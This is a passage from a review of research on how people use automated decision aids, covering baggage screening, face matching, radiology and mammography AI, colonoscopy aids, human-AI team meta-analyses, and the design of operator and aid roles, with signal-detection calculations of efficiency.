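Zhou mainly compared an aid with two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", with one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Eighteen graduate students each used both designs, with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They knew its reliability, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item.

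With two messages, people's d′ was about 70% above the aid's own at the lowest reliability (70%), 41% above it at the middle one and 11% above it at the highest. Zhou had no unaided condition, so these percentages are not gains in the sense used so far. Zhou estimates that most participants would have had a d′ of roughly 2 without an aid. If so, anyone who ignored the least reliable aid would have had a d′ about 90% above the aid's, and participants may have done slightly worse with that aid than without it.

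The next table works out efficiency from Zhou's estimate of unaided ability.

| Aid reliability | Aid's own d′ | Aided d′, two messages | Optimal d′ if unaided d′ is 2 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 82% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 98% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 96% |

Taken at face value, this result contradicts *Leaving money on the table*, where efficiency fell as aids became more reliable, but the evidence is too weak to count for much. Each reliability level had only six people, and the published analysis implies a standard error of about 0.2 for each average d′. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, assuming that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. People who underuse a good aid can end up less accurate than it, so this rule could hide the inefficiency that other studies found.

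At 90% reliability, people performed much worse with four messages than with two (average d′ of 1.87 against about 2.8, p = 0.003), even though an operator can always reduce the four to two by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that ambiguous messages confuse people when the aid is nearly always right.

Confusion about the ambiguous messages can't fully explain the result, because only about 16 images in 100 received one. A participant who copied the aid's confident messages and guessed on the other 16 would still have had a d′ of about 2.4. So either participants also overruled some of the confident messages, or a few of the six did very badly. As in the 2017 sorting experiments, people didn't automatically benefit from being told how sure the aid was. Zhou varied reliability and alarm design but didn't vary difficulty separately.

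The direction of an aid's errors could matter as much as their number. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had participants screen bags alone or with an aid that tended towards either misses or false alarms. A points system encouraged participants to be cautious, neutral or quick to answer "target". The researchers thought people might prefer an aid whose bias matched their own.

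People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid whatever their own bias was, perhaps because it is easy to believe an alarm from an aid that rarely gives false ones. Neither accuracy nor response times showed that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses. The experiment compared speed and accuracy across conditions, but it had no benchmark for efficiency and did not manipulate difficulty.

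### Matching faces

A border officer who compares a traveller with a passport photo has a similar job to a baggage screener, but doesn't have to search for anything because both faces are in plain view. If people use an aid badly in this task too, failing to find targets can't be the only reason.

People's average accuracy at matching the faces of strangers is often only 70–80%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). For someone without a response bias, that is a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7.

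*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system before giving their own. The systems were more than 90% accurate. They improved people's sensitivity by 0.71 to 1.28 standard deviations, a large gain, but aided people consistently did worse than the system alone.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, then reanalysed the same data with a Bayesian hierarchical model to measure efficiency. Performance was closest to the least efficient strategies they tested. As in the knife searches, the gap between people and the system was about as large as simple, inefficient strategies would produce. This isn't an independent replication of the gap, because the reanalysis used existing data.

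A person can also add very little in this task. With a 93% reliable system and independent errors, even someone with a d′ of 1.7 who used the aid perfectly would only reduce the errors from 70 to about 61 in 1,000 pairs. Human oversight can help more if the system makes mistakes that are obvious to people, as facial recognition sometimes does, but the officer has to overrule those mistakes without also overruling many correct decisions.

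*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* comes closest to testing how the benefit of an aid depends on task difficulty. People working alone were less accurate when they had less time, and the aid improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. This supports the claim that aids help most on hard tasks, although time pressure may make face matching hard in a different way than similar faces do.

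The effect of time pressure on efficiency is less clear. People still did worse than the system alone, even though they knew how accurate it was. But when a system is much better than its users, people who rely on it more under time pressure should get closer to the optimum. People with little time to decide know that the task is hard, which may make it easier for them to defer to the system than when the images are difficult but they have plenty of time. Comparing performance with the optimum at each level of time pressure would show whether efficiency rises or falls.

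### Far more threats than in real work

Half of the images in the 2019 study contained a gun or a knife, and 30% of Zhou's contained a forbidden item. Huegli and colleagues used rates as low as 12.5% for all threats and 4.2% for bombs. At real checkpoints, the share is extremely low, and airports raise it to about 2–4% by inserting images of fake threats and sending testers through with simulated weapons. Laboratory studies of face matching tend to use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs, although few travellers carry someone else's passport.

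Targets are more common in experiments than in real screening, which probably matters more for how people react to alarms than for the ranking of good and bad aids. In Huegli's experiment, bombs appeared in 4.2% of images, and only 12 of the 46 alarms were correct. Working screeners see many more false alarms between real bombs. Boskemper and colleagues found similar performance when they changed the prevalence of knives, but a laboratory session of about an hour can't reproduce months in which nearly every alarm is false.

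## Medical reading with AI and pooled studies of human–AI teams

Radiologists do much the same job as baggage screeners, and many now work with an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists used one to read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but access to it did not make them more accurate on average.

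### An experiment with chest X-rays

The radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The main analysis covered cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart and the centre of the chest. For each kind of finding, the AI displayed a probability, such as 30%, and the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

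Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists.

The radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. They learned how it had performed against other radiologists and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. But the AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so the results describe how doctors used a system much older than today's best.

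Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The AI alone scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88. If the two evidence curves are equally wide, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and 1.7. Most of the radiologists could have improved by copying the AI, and a little more by combining its predictions well with their own.

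When they had the AI's help, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their probabilities didn't get detectably closer to the correct answers. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the correct answers.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence:

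ln(reported odds) = b × ln(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × ln(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who weighs both correctly has a b and a d of 1. The radiologists had an estimated b of 0.26 and d of 0.88. When the AI's prediction should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10, they multiplied them by only about 1.8. This is disuse, as in the laboratory, and it may be more severe, since the people who sorted Vibranium moved their cutoffs about half as far as they should have, while the radiologists' weights amount to about 30% of the full shift.

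In the best-fitting model, radiologists also make a second mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 50%. The AI predicts 40%, which looks like further evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, and if it usually predicts about 60% for shadows like this one, its 40% is a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where a correct calculation would have lowered them.

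A rival model that correctly accounts for the overlap gives a b of 0.53 and a d of 1.02. It fitted worse, but its estimates also imply that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of model.

The next table groups the readings by how the AI's prediction looks to someone who ignores the overlap. The error is the distance between the reported probability and the correct answer. It averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The last row is a weighted average of the other rows.

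| How the AI's prediction looks | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker evidence than it is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger evidence than it is | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Evidence in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All readings | 100% | about 0 | −0.08 |

Perfect use of the AI would have removed about a third of the radiologists' error, but they removed almost none of it. Part of the possible improvement may come from correcting their habit of giving probabilities that were too high or too low, which has nothing to do with the AI. This is still the closest medical evidence to the laboratory measure of efficiency, and the radiologists did worse than participants in the 2017 laboratory study, who achieved about 44% of the available gain.

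It also differs from the 2022 experiment, in which people judged numbers and their efficiency did not depend on whether the evidence was correlated. Numbers may be easier to handle than shadows. Neither study shows how people treat overlapping evidence in general.

### Which cases and which radiologists gain

Radiologists did better with the AI when its prediction that a condition was absent was confident, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse with it. A case that leaves a radiologist unsure is a hard one, so the second result seems to support the claim that people gain most on hard cases.

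Some of that second pattern may be due to chance, however. A radiologist who happens to give a healthy patient a very low probability of disease on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without an AI, so the AI will seem to have done harm. The same problem may affect the first three rows of the table. The pattern for the AI's own confidence is less vulnerable to this problem, because the AI's prediction for an image doesn't vary between readings.

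Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show that such chance variation can mislead. They analysed 140 radiologists from the same project on 15 diagnostic tasks. At first, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more from the AI, gaining 0.36 points for each extra point of error without it. When the team measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the gain on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools also didn't reliably predict who would gain.

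This result does not reproduce the laboratory pattern, but it is not strong evidence against it, because all the radiologists read similar cases and differences in skill between professionals may be too small to have much effect on gain.

Radiologists' beliefs about themselves may matter more. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, according to Agarwal and colleagues. This fits the idea that people underuse aids because they misjudge their own ability, although the finding concerns how much radiologists gained, not how far they were from the optimum.

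*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors with AI performed worse than senior doctors with AI after adjusting for the type of scan (p = 0.005). If both groups used the AI ideally, their performance would be much closer than without it. With the 93% aid, for instance, ideal operators with an unaided d′ of 1 and 2 could reach 2.96 and 3.23. The remaining gap could mean that juniors underuse the AI, or that the AIs in these studies weren't good enough to close it.

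### Two years in a working hospital service

Experiments rarely last long enough to show whether professionals get better at using an aid. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

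The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell whether disuse has worn off, because that also depends on the AI's own accuracy. Rejecting 12% of the AI's positive findings could be exactly right if 12% were false, but radiologists would still be overruling it too often if only 5% were. Software updates or a change in the patients could also have made the alarms more convincing.

The differences between radiologists are easier to interpret. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they saw very different patients, they can't all have given the AI the right weight. An average for the whole hospital would hide these differences, as the average cutoff may have hidden similar ones in the 2017 experiments.

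Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at follow-up scans, taken within 30 days, of patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report. In 54% of those scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots. Patient mortality didn't change after the AI was introduced.

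### What the MASAI mammography trial can show

Randomised trials of screening give stronger evidence that patients benefit. In Sweden's MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard there, or with AI support. The AI sorted mammograms by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read low- or intermediate-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, and the AI also gave the radiologists decision support.

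Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis, as given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", which is different from d′.

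| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′, calculated from these rates | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The higher hit rate was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the new arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The reduction in interval cancers was not significant, and the trial showed only that AI-supported reading didn't lead to substantially more of them.

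The hit rates match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. A rate calculated this way can rise when screening finds slow-growing tumours that wouldn't have come to light within two years. Here, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The European panel thinks the extra detections are a real benefit because most of the tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

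These results are good news for a screening programme, but they don't show how well radiologists used the AI, because the published comparison has no result for the AI alone. If the AI alone would have found 70% of the cancers at the same false alarm rate of 1.5%, the radiologists added a great deal. If it would have found 85%, they rejected some of its correct detections. The trial would have reported the same 80.5% in either case. In the second case, the gap between 85% and 80.5% would be only the minimum loss, because a radiologist who used the AI perfectly could do better than the AI alone.

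The trial also changed several things at once. Some mammograms went from two readers to one, and the readers got new information. The higher hit rate might come from radiologists paying more attention to risky cases, from the AI's support on individual images, or from both. A hospital may not need to know which if the whole arrangement works, but judging whether the radiologists gave the AI enough weight requires separating the two effects.

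In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI acted as a third reader, and the radiologists first judged each mammogram without seeing its results. A mammogram with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. Because the AI and the radiologists judged the same images separately, researchers can measure how much their errors overlap.

### Colonoscopy and the endoscopists who gain

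During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The aid marks suspicious spots on the video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

A randomised trial in Galicia, Spain, tested whether weaker and stronger doctors gain equally from a detection aid. The trial included 4,824 follow-up examinations, according to its abstract, which Floyd (2026) quotes in *The Average Is Nobody's Result*. Among doctors with detection rates below 54.5%, the aid raised the rate from 45.5% to 52.1%. Among the others, the rate was 65.9% without the aid and 63.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

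The abstract doesn't include a test of whether the two effects differ, but a rough calculation from its intervals suggests that the aid's relative effect was about 1.20 times as large for the weaker group (95% interval roughly 1.03 to 1.40), so the difference is probably real. Chance variation in the doctors' earlier scores can't have produced it, because the researchers chose the split in advance and compared examinations with and without the aid within each group.

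Other studies have mixed results. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports a trial in which the aid didn't increase adenoma detection, which was about 54% without it. The aid did help find serrated lesions, another kind of growth, but not among doctors who had performed 10,000 or more colonoscopies. By contrast, Floyd cites a trial in Hong Kong and mainland China in which experts gained more than non-experts (9.5 percentage points against 5.4). AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 points at hospitals that adopted the aid, and the findings suggested a benefit even for doctors who already had high rates.

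Floyd found 21 abstracts that reported results separately for different groups of doctors. Seven showed a larger benefit for the weaker group and four for the stronger one. The Galician result supports the idea that people gain more when they find a task harder, but this is not a settled finding in colonoscopy.

None of these trials can measure efficiency, because the aid can't perform a colonoscopy alone. A person has to steer the camera, and the aid can't mark an adenoma that never comes into view. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so it can't be converted into d′.

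### When wrong advice does harm

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists did worse when the AI's predictions were less accurate, both overall and on half of the individual conditions. Results like this don't show overuse by themselves, although they often serve as evidence that doctors trust AI too much. A screener with a d′ of 2 who used the 93% aid perfectly would still accept 62% of its wrong labels, because using the aid this way prevents more errors than it causes.

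Better evidence of overuse comes from cases that people could have recognised in advance. Agarwal's radiologists could see when the AI gave a middling probability, and on those cases they did worse with its prediction than without it. Seeing the prediction would not lower average accuracy for someone who weighed the evidence correctly. This result suggests overuse, whereas the general finding for the same radiologists was disuse.

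The two findings are consistent if the radiologists didn't vary their response to the AI enough. The fixed-shift screener gives the 60% aid too much weight and the 96% aid too little. The radiologists seem to have done something similar from one image to the next, changing their judgments too much when the AI added little information and not enough when it added a lot. Telling them to trust the AI more would help when its predictions are confident, but could make their judgments worse when its predictions are uncertain.

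An older result from mammography also suggests overuse. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 radiologists read 180 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The original study had found no average effect. According to Floyd, the reanalysis found that the software raised the 44 less able readers' hit rate on 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. The six best readers' hit rate on the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points, or about two cancers each.

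Those readers may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. If the software was also bad at finding the hardest cancers, it would have misled them most on the cases where their skill mattered most. But the estimate comes from only six people, the researchers called their method exploratory, and the software is from an earlier generation. The estimate is more a reason to check how an aid affects the best readers on hard cases than a measure of how today's systems affect them.

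### Teams compared with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and covered many tasks besides medicine. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, in units of standard deviations.

| Experiments | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
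|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | same comparison | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI alone did better than people alone, it also did better than the two together. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

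These results are consistent with the laboratory pattern, though they don't fully test it. When the AI was stronger than its users, they gained a lot from it but still performed well below the optimum. The optimum is at least as good as the AI alone, so the average shortfall in those experiments was at least 0.54. When people were stronger than the AI, teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone, but they may still have been far from the optimum, which the meta-analysis didn't calculate. The meta-analysis also can't separate the effect of a better AI from that of a harder task, because either one makes the AI stronger relative to its users.

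Comparing a team with the better of the human or the AI alone is slightly unfair to the team, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance. This bias can hardly explain a shortfall of half a standard deviation. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or AI.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average, as with the ratings in the 2017 sorting task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that people had too little chance to learn how to use such information. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had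 30 trials and no practice.

Teams did somewhat better relative to their better member in studies with feedback than in studies without it (difference 0.34, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.69), but the Bayes factor was only 2.4. The evidence for this difference was stronger among studies that also explained the AI's answers (Bayes factor 21), although only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback. Berger and colleagues point out that these comparisons are between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally.

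Feedback alone is not enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it on every trial and still did worse than the aid. However, the aid's answers came without explanations, and participants used it for only 150 trials, whereas the radiologists who read scans for blood clots had two years with theirs.

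## Improving the use of aids in high-stakes work

Participants in the 2017 sorting experiments knew how reliable the aid was and got feedback on every trial, but still lost more than half of the aid's possible benefit. Perhaps they couldn't interpret its ratings, since "Orange 2.14" means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. If so, a clearer display should help.

### Clearer displays of the aid's evidence

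In three experiments published in 2019, Bartlett and McCarley tested five ways of displaying the strength of the aid's evidence. Participants again sorted speckled images into orange and blue, alone or with a 93% reliable aid. In the first two experiments, the aid's answer came with a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it came with a verbal expression of confidence, alone or with a spatial display. If the aid generated its evidence as it did in 2017, a raw value of 1.22, a ratio of 39 to 1 and a confidence of 97.5% would all represent the same strength of evidence.

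Bartlett and McCarley again compared people's efficiency with that of benchmark strategies. People performed about as well as they would have using some of the least efficient strategies, and the format made little difference.

A likelihood ratio is what an ideal user needs to know about the aid, but they also have to weigh it against their own evidence. People looking at an unclear image can't tell that it favors blue by, say, 5 to 1. No change to the aid's display gives them those odds, which may be why none of the formats helped.

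Simpler labels don't seem to help much either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, with a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, these students rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and overall the labels brought no benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues measured how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones, not how close they came to an optimum.

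They also describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots making decisions about in-flight icing could see the aid's current confidence. These pilots were less likely to accept its advice uncritically, but many reported always disagreeing with it when confidence was low, even though low-confidence advice was sometimes right.

### Telling operators how often the aid is right

An aid's specification often gives its hit rate, but an operator responding to an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are real. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested whether it matters which of these numbers people are given.

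Sixty students kept a simulated swarm of drones on course while watching for threats in the drones' photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and a detector raised an alarm when it registered a threat. Each student worked with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and a better one (d′ of 3). One group learned each detector's overall success rate (74% for the weaker and 90% for the better). Another learned its predictive values, which are how often it was right when it raised an alarm (54% and 78%) and when it didn't (92% and 97%). The remaining group learned its hit rate (87% and 93%) and its correct rejection rate (69% and 89%).

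| Information | Silences accepted unchecked, weaker detector | Silences accepted unchecked, better detector | Total score, weaker detector | Total score, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Students who were told the aid's hit and correct rejection rates had lower total scores than either of the other groups (p = 0.008 and p = 0.014). They kept leaving the steering task to check for threats when the aid was silent, although its silences were nearly always correct. The groups didn't differ detectably in how they responded to alarms or how accurately they detected threats, so better information mainly freed attention for steering. Students given predictive values accepted the aid's silences most often, but those given the plain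 success rate had about the same total score.

Du and colleagues measured reliance and task scores but had no unaided condition, so efficiency can't be calculated. They treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if 92% of the aid's silences are correct, people should leave 92% of them unchecked. This is close to probability matching. The operator can't tell which silences are wrong before checking, so if one is worth the time to check, usually all of them are. The total scores are therefore better evidence than how close people came to 92%.

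The comparison also put the group given hit and correct rejection rates at a disadvantage, because nobody learned that 30% of trials contained a threat, and they needed that figure to convert the rates into predictive values. But predictive values change with prevalence. If only 1% of trials had contained a threat, about 8% of the better detector's alarms would have been real instead of 78%. An airport that displayed the predictive value from a laboratory test would badly mislead its staff.

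### Letting operators check the aid's reasoning

Accuracy figures describe an aid's average performance, but an explanation can help people judge a single recommendation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 participants, who each chose between two uninhabited vehicles 120 times. The aid was either 65% or 90% reliable, but participants knew only that it was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable.

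With medium transparency, the aid displayed its final scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel consumption and risk of discovery. With high transparency, it also displayed how hazards such as thunderstorms had changed those scores. People could then check its calculations against the map and notice if the aid had left out a storm.

Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit when someone accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. The hit rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. With medium transparency, people had fewer hits when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable, but with high transparency there was no detectable difference.

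Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had removed the extra disuse of the less reliable aid. That conclusion may be too strong, because people scored a hit only if they both accepted the right plan and judged the information correctly. Some of the improvement could have come from people spotting faults in the information better, rather than from accepting more good advice.

Higher transparency didn't help people catch the 90% reliable aid's wrong recommendations. They rejected 65% of these with high transparency and 67% with medium, though each person saw at most 12, so the estimates are rough. With high transparency, participants decided faster (13.5 seconds against 18.0) and found the work slightly less demanding. Gegoff and colleagues measured how accurately people accepted and rejected advice, but they couldn't measure gain or efficiency without an unaided condition.

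High transparency also improved people's use of the 75% aid in Tatasciore's experiment, so the benefit is probably real for this kind of task. It may not apply to screening, because the vehicle task involves arithmetic that anyone can check against a map, whereas a red frame on an X-ray image only marks where to look, and the screener still has to work out what the object is.

### Training, feedback and a direct hint

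Another approach is to teach people when to use the aid rather than change the aid itself. In Liang and colleagues' second experiment, 162 students judged which way dots were moving and could wait one second for an algorithm's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. In training, without the algorithm, they were right on about 94% of easy trials and 53% of hard ones.

Half of the students trained only on easy trials, and the others trained on hard ones as well. The students with hard training later requested a recommendation on 40% of hard trials, compared with 30% for the rest. Showing students summaries of their results after each block of trials had no overall effect on requests, but among those trained only on easy trials, students who got the summaries made fewer requests (on 15% of all trials, compared with 24% for those who didn't). Liang and colleagues suggest that these students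 used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

In the third experiment, 33 of the 65 students got a direct hint that using the algorithm for the harder images could bring them to 70% correct. After each block, they also saw how much better or worse they would have done by following it on every hard trial. These students requested the algorithm on 56% of hard trials and were right on 65% of them, compared with 47% and 63% for the students without the hint. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

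Liang and colleagues measured requests for the aid and percent correct, not efficiency in d′ units. On the hard trials, people working alone could barely beat chance, so 70% was close to the best possible score, and even the students with the hint scored below that.

Feedback can also encourage people to try to outperform an aid. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and others, in which people had a simple rule for guessing which students had made the honours roll. The rule was right 70% of the time, and the instructions for some participants included a warning that people who tried to beat it did worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway, and they did so more when they got feedback.

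### When only one alarm in eight is real

Training people to follow an aid more closely can also do harm if most of its alarms are false. When 1 bag in 100 holds a knife, the 93% aid gives 93 correct alarms and 693 false ones per 10,000 bags, so about 12% of its alarms are correct.

Of the 9,214 bags that the aid doesn't flag, 7 contain a knife, or about 1 in 1,300. Even an aid with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would be right on only 16% of its alarms, as Du and colleagues calculate in a similar example.

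The right response to an alarm depends on these odds and on how bad missing a knife is compared with stopping a harmless bag. The table uses the formula for the best cutoffs, and its ratios show how strong the screener's own evidence from the image has to be.

| Prevalence and costs | After an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, both errors equally bad | Stop the bag unless the image favours "harmless" by 13 to 1 | Stop it only if the image favours "knife" by 13 to 1 |
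| 1%, both errors equally bad | Stop it only if the image favours "knife" by 7.5 to 1 | Stop it only if the image favours "knife" by 1,315 to 1 |
| 1%, a miss 99 times as bad | Stop it unless the image favours "harmless" by 13 to 1 | Stop it only if the image favours "knife" by 13 to 1 |
| 1%, a miss 1,000 times as bad | Stop it unless the image favours "harmless" by 134 to 1 | Stop it if the image favours "knife" by 1.3 to 1 |

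If knives are rare and both errors are equally bad, the screener should clear most of the flagged bags. Stopping all of them would produce 700 errors, including 7 missed knives, while clearing every bag would produce 100. No airport would clear every bag, because a missed knife is much worse than a needless search. If it is 99 times as bad, the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity of knives, and the best responses are the same as when half the bags hold knives.

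Even then, the screener shouldn't follow every alarm. With a d′ of 2 and the best cutoffs, a screener would correctly dismiss 267 of the 693 false alarms and miss only one of the 93 knives the aid had flagged.

Advice about using an aid is more useful when it is specific to the job, such as "About 12 in 100 alarms here are real. Search the bag unless you can clearly see that the object is harmless." "Trust the aid more" is bad general advice because it doesn't distinguish between the alarms, 88% of which are false, and the silences, which are almost always correct. It would help a screener who overrules too many alarms when a miss would do great harm, but it would hurt the performance of one who already stops too many harmless bags or uses a weak aid.

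### Who should make the decision

An organisation can also change who decides. The next table compares several arrangements for screening 10,000 bags, 100 of which hold a knife. The screener has a d′ of 2, and the aid is the one just described. Their errors are independent, and a missed knife counts as much as 99 unnecessary stops. A screener who works alone or judges separately from the aid uses a neutral cutoff.

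| Arrangement | Knives found | Harmless bags stopped | Bags the screener views | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 84 | 1,571 | 10,000 | 3,141 |
| Screener with aid, best cutoffs | 95 | 527 | 10,000 | 1,054 |
| Screener with aid, fixed shift of 0.647 | 93 | 709 | 10,000 | 1,418 |
| Aid alone | 93 | 693 | 0 | 1,386 |
| Aid as first filter, screener checks alarms with the best cutoff | 92 | 426 | 786 | 1,220 |
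| Separate judgments, stop if either flags the bag | 99 | 2,154 | 10,000 | 2,264 |
| Separate judgments, stop only if both flag it | 78 | 110 | 10,000 | 2,264 |

Letting an operator decide after seeing the aid's answer works best in theory. Meyer and Kuchar cite a proof that this kind of arrangement is always at least as good as combining separate judgments, provided everyone uses the available information optimally. People usually don't, and the screener with the fixed shift does slightly worse than the aid alone. This arrangement makes most sense when the operator and the aid are about equally good and make different mistakes, or when the operator has information that the aid lacks, such as a patient's history.

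Letting the aid decide makes sense when it is much better than the operators and its errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. In the face-matching data that Bartlett and colleagues reanalysed, people who saw the system's answer consistently did worse than the system alone. Letting the aid decide is harder to justify when one miss could be catastrophic, or when the cases may change in ways nobody has tested.

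An aid that clears most cases and passes the rest to a person suits work with many cases and few signals. In the table, this saves the screener from viewing 92% of the bags and misses fewer than three more knives than the best use of the aid would. Finding those knives would take about 26 hours of viewing at 10 seconds a bag, which is worthwhile if a miss is serious enough. The screener would also see a knife in about one bag in eight instead of one in a hundred, which may make it easier to stay alert. However, the screener never sees the 7 knives that the aid misses, so the arrangement depends on the aid having a high hit rate.

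With separate judgments, the operator decides before seeing the aid's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two. The operator then can't overrule the aid or look less carefully because of its answer. Stopping every bag that either of them flags finds the most knives, but it stops about three times as many harmless bags as the aid alone. This rule is better than using the aid alone only if a miss is at least 248 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Acting only when both flag a problem makes sense when false alarms are the worse error, such as when an alarm leads to risky surgery.

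The choice between relying on a person and relying on an aid may depend on more than detection rates. A law or professional rule may require a person to decide, and someone facing a police search or a cancer diagnosis can reasonably expect a human to explain the decision and reconsider it. A person can also notice that a scanner is broken, or that a bag contains something dangerous that the aid was never designed to find.

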